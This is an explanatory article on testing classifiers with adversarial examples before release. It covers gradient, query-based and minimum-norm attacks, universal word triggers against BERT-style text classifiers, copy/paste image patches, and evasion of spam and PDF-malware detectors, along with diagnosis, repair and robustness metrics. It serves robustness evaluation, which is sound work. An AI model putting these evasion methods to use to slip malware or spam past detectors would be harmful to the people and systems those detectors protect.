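# Testing and comparing classifiers with adversarial examples before deployment

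## Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or selected so that a classifier gets it wrong, while its correct label stays the same. A classifier assigns an input to one of a set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most classifiers score each class and return the one with the highest score, so they make an error when a wrong class scores above the right one. An attack is a procedure, automatic or human, that searches for inputs that cause such errors. Developers attack their own classifiers before release to find weaknesses and to decide which of several candidate models is most robust.

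Most of the research uses images, often from two public datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Every number is a brightness level, which researchers write either on a scale from 0 to 255 or, after dividing by 255, from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 on the second scale is therefore a change of eight brightness levels on the first.

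### Test accuracy and the worst case

To measure ordinary accuracy, a developer runs the classifier on labelled inputs held back from training and calculates the share it gets right. The result is an average over inputs like those in the test set. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with a low average loss can still do arbitrarily badly on any single input, which matters where even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. Testing on more random inputs is unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

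Image classifiers can rarely fail under random changes to an image and still fail under very small chosen ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network on MNIST that misclassified 1.64% of test images. They then searched for a small change to each training image that would make the network misclassify it. This reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, with an average change of 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of nearly twice that size (a standard deviation of 0.1) caused no errors in the same network, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Noise of 0.3 caused 5% errors. Even with noise of 1.0, which left the digits hardly readable to people, accuracy in their demonstration was 51%.

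Training a classifier to be more accurate on unaltered images does not by itself remove its vulnerability to adversarial examples. *CÆNL* (2026) reports image classifiers that had improved in this way but still gave at most one correct answer out of 5,000 under attack.

Developers have two reasons to want this information before release. The first is that somebody may attack the system. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that spam and fraud classifiers can degrade rapidly once in use because adversaries learn to defeat them. The only remedy at the time was to rebuild the classifier by hand, repeatedly. The second reason applies even when nobody has a motive to attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a determined search for errors fails, the developer has strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause errors either. The strength of that evidence depends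 on the quality of the search.

### Origins

The field began with spam filters. In early 2004 John Graham-Cumming, the author of the POPFile filter, described sending himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. According to the BBC's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he used each copy that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned the best words to add. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, showed that a limited number of carefully chosen changes to an email would deceive linear spam filters, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) recounts. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, extended the idea to non-linear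 classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's score. In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for changes to images that people could hardly see and that fooled the best neural networks of the day. Their result drew so much attention that many later researchers dated the subject from 2014, a mistake that the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) set out to correct.

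### Threat models, budgets and norms

Testers can't say whether a classifier resists attack until they specify which attacks count. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues note that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a truck.

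Attackers usually try to make the classifier return either any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Some applications narrow the goal further. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless.

What the attacker may change comes down, for images, to a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change to the input that the threat model allows. Measuring the size of a change requires a norm, and four are in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed, and ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image can look alike under one norm and very different under another:

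| Change to an image of 3,072 values | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Ten values by 0.5 each | 10 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.5 |

The faint change over the whole image and the ten conspicuous dots are nearly the same size under ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, now the usual one for CIFAR-10, allows only the faint change, while an ℓ0 budget of ten allows only the dots.

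The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could withstand. Norms also only roughly represent what real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend their use because a classifier that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, even though passing does not imply robustness to them.

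The third part of the threat model is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, describe the usual version, in which the attacker knows the architecture, parameters, loss function, gradients and any defence mechanism, but acts only after training and cannot alter the training data or the finished model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, sort them by what the model returns to the attacker (only the predicted label, the top few scores, or all the scores) and by whether the attacker can send trial queries at all. For example, a face-recognition service may return only "match" or "no match", and someone who wants to get malware past a company's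 internal scanner may be unable to query it beforehand.

White-box attacks are the natural choice for a test before release because the developer already has the model. The choice also follows a principle that cryptographers attribute to Auguste Kerckhoffs, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works and to depend only on the secrecy of something small and replaceable, such as a key. A classifier that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box attackers with the same budget, but the converse does not hold.

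Once the threat model is fixed, the tester attacks every input in a test set and reports the attacked accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Papers often call this figure "robust accuracy", but it is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that no allowed change can make the model misclassify. Many papers also report an attack success rate, which Jung and Szyller define as a share of only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 360 of those, the success rate is 360/900, or 40%, and the attacked accuracy is 540/1,000, or 54%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because their denominators differ, so one paper's success rate cannot be compared directly with another's attacked accuracy.

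### A linear example

Why should tiny changes have such large effects? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest classifier there is. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

If the score s is positive the answer is "cat", and if it is negative the answer is "dog". Now let an attacker who wants "dog" change every value by at most ε. The best move is to lower each value that has a positive weight by ε and raise each value that has a negative weight by ε. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, and the total drop is

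$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon \times n \times (\text{average absolute weight})$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score drops by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, though each input value contributes only about 0.0003. An image with a score of +0.5, well inside the cat class, ends at −0.46.

Random noise moves the score much less than the worst-case change does. If the sign of each change is random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so on average they cancel. With all weights at the same absolute size of 0.01, the typical net movement is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is some 55 times smaller than the worst case. This ratio is √n for n input values, so the advantage of a chosen direction over a random one grows with the number of input values. Szegedy and colleagues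 had seen this pattern in their noise experiments.

Goodfellow and colleagues checked the arithmetic on a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after the worst-case change with ε = 0.25. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change this large.

They also argued that deep neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their designers build them to behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found evidence against it. An ordinary image and its adversarial counterpart lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network was more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example explains how many small changes can add up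 to a large one, but it is an incomplete account of deep networks.

It did lead to a useful attack, the fast gradient sign method, which for a network uses the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient shows whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The method computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes little compute but is weak, so it serves as a minimum test. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) states the common view that a model that fails against it cannot count as robust in any meaningful sense.

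### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, so a direction that helps the attack at the start may not help halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues made standard runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
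2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: put back to the nearest allowed value any pixel that has left the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model now errs.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss and y for the correct label,

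$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

The method is called "descent" even though the loss goes up, because it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss. The projection keeps each pixel within the budget. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and the budget is eight levels, so it may range from 92 to 108. If the search starts it at 105, a step of two levels takes it to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The projection also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255, so the result is still an image.

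The attack of Biggio and colleagues already worked this way, stepping along the gradient and projecting the altered sample back whenever it strayed too far from the original. Mądry and colleagues added a study of how reliable the search is. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, and each run of PGD climbs only a nearby one. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the peaks were far apart but almost equally high. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that such an attack might miss isolated higher peaks.

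The number of steps still matters. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained on attacked images to make it robust, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The single-step attack reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%, all with the same budget of 8/255. On MNIST they also varied the number of restarts, keeping the worst result for each image. The same model's accuracy under attack was 93.2% with 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% with 100 steps from twenty starting points. Twenty steps of 2/255 is still a common setting. *CARD* (2026), a method for training small robust models with the help of larger ones, uses it alongside AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks.

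### Searching without gradients

Sometimes an attacker can't use the gradient, either because they can only send queries or because the model's scores are flat, noisy or pass through a step that has no derivative. The attacker can then estimate which direction to move the image by testing small changes. The obvious method is to nudge each pixel value up and down in turn and see how the score changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a single step takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries.

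Uesato and colleagues turned simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an older optimization technique, into an attack. SPSA changes all the pixels slightly at once. The attack tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier has made an error.

1. Draw a random direction v by tossing a coin for every pixel: +1 or −1.
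2. Query the model twice, at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small number.
3. Divide the difference between the two margins by 2δ. This gives the slope along v. Multiply it by v to get an estimate of the whole gradient.
4. Do the same for a batch of random directions and average the estimates.
5. Take a step that lowers the margin, and project back into the budget as in PGD.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and the margin is 1.2 at x + δv and 1.6 at x − δv. The slope along v is (1.2 − 1.6)/0.02 = −20, so the margin falls in the direction of v and the search moves that way.

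Two queries give some information about all 3,072 pixels. For a linear score with weights w, the slope along v is the sum of all the terms w<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>. Multiplying the slope by v<sub>i</sub> gives w<sub>i</sub>, the weight for pixel i, plus many terms with random signs that cancel on average. A single estimate is mostly noise. In the linear example above, the weight is 0.01, while the sum of the other terms is typically about 0.55 in size. But a step against even one such estimate never raises a linear score, because it changes the score by −α times the square of the slope. Averaging over a batch makes the steps more efficient, but each direction needs two queries, so a batch of 100 directions takes 200 queries per step.

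A gradient describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood, but δ is a finite distance, so SPSA also responds to changes that the gradient misses. This makes it useful to a developer who has full access to the model and suspects that its gradients are misleading. SPSA needs scores, however. For models that return only a label, Suya and colleagues describe attacks that usually start from an image the model already puts in the wrong class and move it towards the original, keeping the label wrong as the difference shrinks.

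### Searching for the smallest change

PGD and SPSA, as described here, look for an error within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem in 2013. Their method minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for a chosen wrong class, and searched for the weighting at which the classifier only just assigned the image to that class. This was slow because each image needed its own weighting.

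*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack, which is closer to PGD with a changing budget. It alternates between two adjustments.

The first adjusts ε. Until the search finds an error, it estimates the distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient, as if the model were linear. In the linear example, if a cat image has a score of 0.5 and the absolute values of the model's weights add up to 30.72, the image lies 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016 from the boundary, or about four brightness levels per pixel. This estimate is exact for the linear model but only a first guess for a network. Once the search has found an error, it shrinks ε by a small fraction to see whether a smaller change also causes an error. If the error disappears,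 it increases ε again by a small fraction.

The second adjustment changes the image by taking one gradient step that lowers the margin, then projecting the result to within the current ε of the original image. So the search crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller steps, and it returns the smallest change that produced an error.

One run of such an attack is enough to measure accuracy at every budget. For example, suppose a model gets one of five test images wrong without any attack, and the other four need changes of 2, 5, 9 and 14 brightness levels. Its attacked accuracy is 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. Plotting these values against the budget ε gives the robustness curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) stresses that each distance is an upper bound on the smallest change that would fool the model,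 because the attack may have missed a smaller one.

Even the choice of software library can affect how close an attack comes to the true minimum. *AttackBench* (2024) scored attacks by how close their results came to the smallest changes that any attack in its pool had found, with 100 as the best score. On one model, under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD implementations from five libraries all fooled the classifier on every image, using about 1,000 forward passes each, but their scores ranged from 77.4 to 96.9. Naming only PGD in a test report therefore leaves part of the attack unspecified.

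### Transfer attacks and other kinds of input

A transfer attack makes adversarial examples against one model, which the attacker has full access to, and uses them to attack another. Its success depends on how similar the two models are, so a target that resists a transfer attack may still be vulnerable to a direct attack.

All of this assumes that any small change to the numbers is legitimate, which is not true for text, malware and medical classifiers. Testers of these classifiers have to write other rules for what the attacker may do. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest capping the number of words the attacker may alter, so that the message keeps its meaning. For a chest X-ray classifier, a sensible rule might allow changes in exposure and sensor noise but forbid any change that would lead a radiologist to a different diagnosis.

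A change to malware, whatever its size, must leave it working as malware. In a PDF, embedded objects are easy to add but hard to remove without corrupting the file. In their main experiment, Biggio and colleagues therefore let the attacker add objects, and with them the keywords that the detector counts, but never remove any. They limited the number of keywords the attacker could add. Their data were 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and they set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere and the keyword with the most favourable weight stays the best choice until its count reaches the cap. Attackers without access to the detector itself did almost as well by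 training a substitute on 100 files, using the real detector's answers as labels, and attacking the substitute.

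## Using the errors to diagnose a classifier's weaknesses

A successful attack gives the developer a list of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. To repair the classifier, the developer also needs to know what those errors have in common. As in debugging, the developer confirms that each error is real, isolates the part of the input change that causes it, groups similar errors and proposes an explanation. If the explanation correctly predicts errors on new inputs, the developer repairs the classifier and attacks it again in a different way.

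The steps are easiest to follow in text, because a person can read the change. The main example is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a claim, called the "hypothesis", and decides whether the premise implies the claim (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music", so the correct label is entailment.

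Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single word that would cause errors when placed in front of any claim. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as with a pixel. But a network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding e estimates how the loss would change if another word with embedding e′ took its place:

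$$(e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

The search starts with "the", ranks every word in the vocabulary by this estimate, averaged over a batch of examples, and moves to the word that most favours the chosen wrong label. One word it found, "nobody", reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three classifiers, including one the search had no access to. One of the classifiers labelled 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions. Because the same word causes errors on nearly every pair, the cause can't be specific to any one pair.

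### Checking the correct label

"Nobody a man is making music" is ungrammatical, and a reader could take it for a clumsy denial, which would make "contradiction" a fair answer. But the search also returned "championship", which has no negative meaning and still reduced all three classifiers' accuracy to below 1%, so the weakness is real, although "nobody" alone would not have proved it.

The same problem affects attacks on sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a review is positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review changes its meaning. Their search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted more natural phrases and found triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting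 garbage". They report accuracy as low as 4% on positive reviews. A review that opens with those words may no longer be positive, so some of that drop may not be classifier error.

People can check a sample of the labels. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model rewrite sentences while keeping their labels, and a second model label each rewrite without seeing the intended label. A human reviewer read 100 of the rewrites that passed and judged that 94 had kept the correct label. The failures were subtle, such as "never" softened to "rarely". An invalid label does more harm in a stored test set, where it counts against every model scored on it.

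### Finding what the errors share

When a trigger has several words, the developer can remove them one at a time to see whether the error persists. Wallace and colleagues did this with triggers for a model that answers questions about a paragraph. Every removal weakened the trigger on the model they had built it for. On a different model, removing some of the words raised one trigger's success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%. Those words had exploited quirks of the first model only, so a diagnosis that included them would not have applied to the second.

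In the inference example the trigger is already a single word, so the next step is to compare it with the other triggers. The words that worked best on entailment pairs were "nobody", "never", "sad", "scared" and "championship". On neutral pairs they included "sleeps", "nothing" and "none". Some of these are negations, but "championship" and "sleeps" are not. In the training data, however, all of them ranked high in pointwise mutual information with the labels they produced. This statistic measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict. If a third of all claims are contradictions, but 90% of the claims with a certain word are, the value is log(0.9/0.333), or about 1. "Nobody" had the highest value for contradiction of any word.

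This suggests that the crowd workers who wrote the dataset's claims favoured certain words when they needed a contradiction, and that the classifiers learned to recognize those words instead of comparing the two sentences.

### Testing the explanation on fresh inputs

If the explanation is right, a developer should be able to find new triggers by counting words in the training data, without searching the model. Wallace and colleagues tried three words strongly associated with contradiction in that data: "no", "tv" and "naked". One classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. The success of "tv" is especially good evidence because the word's meaning gives no reason to expect it.

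A trigger shows how much a word can change the classifier's output when someone inserts it in an odd place. Removing such words from ordinary sentences measures how much the classifier normally depends on them. Ravuru and Srivastava did this on another inference dataset, MNLI, with two newer classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They first asked a language model to read 5,000 examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. Statistical filters reduced 625 proposals to ten. One was "the claim contains a negation word", and the odds of contradiction were 2.86 times higher with this pattern than without it.

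They then rewrote pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the label. For example, with the premise "The shop opens every day", the claim "The shop is not open on Sundays" could become "The shop is closed on Sundays", which is still a contradiction. Across 421 such pairs, removing negation lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The classifier does depend on negation, but far less than the trigger attack suggests. The effect of negation alone may be smaller than 7.9 points, because the rewriting removed several patterns at once when they occurred together.

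A strong correlation in the data does not prove that the model uses it. In film reviews, words like "superb" and "worst" passed the statistical filters, but removing them while keeping the sentiment had almost no effect on BERT. RoBERTa showed no clear reliance on three inference patterns that BERT did rely on, so a diagnosis applies to a particular model, even when the cause lies in data that several models share.

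The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the claim. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation did. Ravuru and Srivastava classed the pattern as not exploited because the effect was not statistically significant, but they had only 27 pairs to test. By their own calculation, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, so it's safer to treat the result as inconclusive.

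### Attacks made of recognizable features

The pixel perturbations that PGD finds look random or faintly textured to people, so they show that an image classifier is fragile, but usually not why. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) therefore built attacks from shapes that a person could describe. They made each patch by altering the numbers inside an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and then inserted the patch into photographs. They trained each patch to work on any photograph of one class and at any position, so it could not depend on the details of a single image.

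In one experiment, researchers tried to make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mistake bees for flies. A patch made by changing pixels directly was a jumble of fine patterns. The patch from the generator contained coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier mistakes a bee with colourful balls for a fly. But a hidden pattern in the patch might have caused the error. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the patch with a natural photograph of a traffic light. Pasting one natural image into another like this is called a copy/paste attack. The classifier had labelled the original picture a bee with 55% confidence, but with the traffic light added, it labelled the picture a fly with 97% confidence. The new label is clearly wrong, since the picture shows a bee and a traffic light but no fly.

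This demonstrates that such errors exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. For most of their attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches and displayed the six images, out of 50, on which the chosen patch worked best.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search and counted the results. Their method first makes ten artificial patches for a pair of classes, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activity in a late layer of the classifier. It discards any that the classifier already associates with the target class, tests the 300 best candidates and keeps ten. The results are easy to describe. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope tends to make the classifier label the image "carton", which Casper et al. attribute to bias in the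 dataset.

The search covered each of the 1,000 classes, paired with the five classes that the classifier most often confused it with. It produced 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% of which caused the intended error at least half the time. Another test used patches meant to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, as a stand-in for a car that fails to notice a pedestrian. Only one of those 1,000 patches caused the error at least half the time. The same search method can therefore find thousands of weaknesses or almost none, depending on which classes a developer tests.

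The search method can matter just as much. On a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, Ravuru and Srivastava compared the patterns from their search with the ten single words that had the strongest statistical link to toxicity. The ten words were all insults. The more flexible search also found that the classifier reacted to mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. It covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset tracks, missing "male" and "female". It also listed "idiot" and "stupid" as spurious patterns, though insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Someone who understands the task therefore has to decide whether a model should use the words that statistics show it relies on.

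### Turning a diagnosis into a test suite

Once developers have an explanation, they can write tests for it and run them on every later model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a tool based on this practice from software engineering, with three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, often generated from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way only. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The last two kinds need no labels, because they only compare the model's answers before and after the change.

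They ran the tests on three commercial sentiment services and on two research models. The table gives the percentage of cases each one failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

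BERT and RoBERTa differ by only two points in ordinary accuracy (92.7% and 94.8%), but on the last test BERT failed in most cases while RoBERTa rarely failed. However, RoBERTa did worse than BERT when the testers added a negative phrase. Some failures also reflect the test more than the model. BERT failed 94.6% of the cases with plainly neutral sentences, but its training data contained only positive and negative labels, so the testers had to define "neutral" as a middle range of its scores.

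A test suite, like an attack, covers only what its makers thought of, but it can still widen the search for weaknesses. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### Repair and retest

The simplest repair is to add the attack inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this in rounds for their sentiment classifier, generating new triggers after each round. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, so the triggers still caused errors in more than half of the reviews. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a similar method but includes the label check in the repair. A teacher decides whether each altered image still contains the feature that indicates the class, and the classifier then trains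 on the relabelled images.

What a retest shows depends on where its examples come from. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports a repair that raised accuracy on generated face images from 93.5% to 100% and left ordinary accuracy at 99.7%. This is a good result, but the tests were artificial and of the kind that prompted the repair, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. Small repair sets add to the risk that a repair won't generalize. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the few available examples that break a false association may not represent their groups, in which case a model fitted to them performs poorly on other examples.

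Ravuru and Srivastava tried several repairs for the inference classifiers. The one that did best on BERT trains a small helper model whose only input is which patterns are present, and combines the helper's predictions with the main classifier's during training. The main classifier then gains little by learning what the patterns already predict. The method also gives more weight to rare combinations, such as an entailed claim that contains a negation.

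On neutral pairs with a negation, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.2%. However, the retest has only 87 such pairs and uses much the same pattern as the repair. HANS is a more independent test. Other researchers built it to expose a related shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever the two sentences share their words. For example, "The judge was seen by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge saw the lawyer". BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points.

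The overall accuracy understates how much of the weakness remained, because half of the HANS pairs are entailments and a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. On the other half, accuracy ranged from 1% to 10% across sentence structures before the repair and from 19% to 55% after it. A direct measurement also showed that the repair was partial. Four related methods reduced BERT's reliance on the patterns by an average of 52% to 62% in rewritten pairs not used in the repair. A developer would finish by running the original trigger search again on the repaired model, since different words may now fool it.

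A repair can also trade one kind of error for another. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied a version of the helper-model repair to a toxic-comment classifier, it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of eight identity groups than classifiers repaired with simpler pattern lists, but missed more toxic comments about every group. Averaged over all 16 combinations of group and comment type, the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the average alone would have hidden this tradeoff.

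### What chest X-rays add

Even the first step of the procedure can be hard in a specialised field. An X-ray may show several diseases at once, and radiologists disagree about what they see. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues) cites an old estimate that radiologists misread 32% of abnormal films. The paper used three public datasets. Software had extracted the labels for two of them from radiology reports or from the images' records, and physicians had annotated only 27% of the reports in the third by hand. An attack may therefore move the classifier's answer away from a label that some experts would reject.

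Most earlier studies had classified patients only as healthy or ill, and all of them had used a single chest X-ray dataset. Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models on 18 diseases, mainly with PGD. Because diseases can occur together, they measured top-k accuracy, the share of the k most likely true labels that also appear among the model's k highest predictions. If the true labels are atelectasis, effusion and infiltration, and the model's top three are infiltration, atelectasis and nodule, its top-3 accuracy on that image is two thirds.

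The choice of k in top-k accuracy changed which model looked most robust. Under white-box attack on images from the NIH dataset, the model trained on NIH data had the best top-1 accuracy, 13.8%, but the model trained on PadChest had the best top-3 accuracy, 34.9% compared with 21.4% for the NIH model. The ranking also changed with the source of the test images. The NIH model had the best top-3 accuracy on CheXpert images and the worst on PadChest images.

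Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Confusing two diseases is less serious if they need the same treatment. As a rough measure of seriousness, the researchers counted how often diseases appear together in the NIH data. Infiltration, for example, often appears with atelectasis but rarely with pneumothorax. The researchers then directed the attack towards diagnoses that rarely accompany the original one. By this measure the NIH model was the safest. A model trained on another dataset, RSNA, was the most robust by mean squared error, which reflects how far the attack moves a model's outputs, but its top-1 accuracy under the same attack was 0%.

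The attack on implausible diagnoses also reduced the NIH model's top-1 accuracy to 2.7%, compared with 13.8% when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. The less restricted attacker should do at least as well, so that attack probably missed many errors. Top-1 accuracy also rose, from 3.8% to 8.1%, when Ghamizi and colleagues raised the perturbation budget. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

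## What an attack score proves about one model and about two

An attack score depends on the attack as well as the model, which is why the chest X-ray classifier's accuracy could appear to rise with the perturbation budget. Before drawing conclusions from a score, testers need to distinguish a model's full weakness from the part that the attack finds.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues made this separation with three definitions. Take an input x with the correct label y, and let N(x) be the set of all inputs that the threat model allows an attacker to make from x, including x itself. The loss ℓ measures how bad the answer of the model m is. The adversarial risk is the worst loss anywhere in the allowed set, averaged over inputs:

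$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(m(x'), y)\right]$$

Testers can't compute this by trying every allowed input. With a budget of eight brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the number of allowed images can have about 3,780 digits. An attack f instead picks one allowed input, f(x), for each x. The surrogate risk is the average loss on the inputs it picks:

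$$\hat{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(m(f(x)), y)\right]$$

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the adversarial risk and the surrogate risk, L − L̂(f), the model's obscurity to the attack f. Since f(x) is a member of N(x), its loss can't be greater than the worst loss in N(x). This holds for every input and therefore for the average, so the surrogate risk is never greater than the adversarial risk, and obscurity is never negative.

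Now count the loss as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The adversarial risk becomes one minus the true robust accuracy, and the surrogate risk becomes one minus the attacked accuracy. It follows that

$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{obscurity}$$

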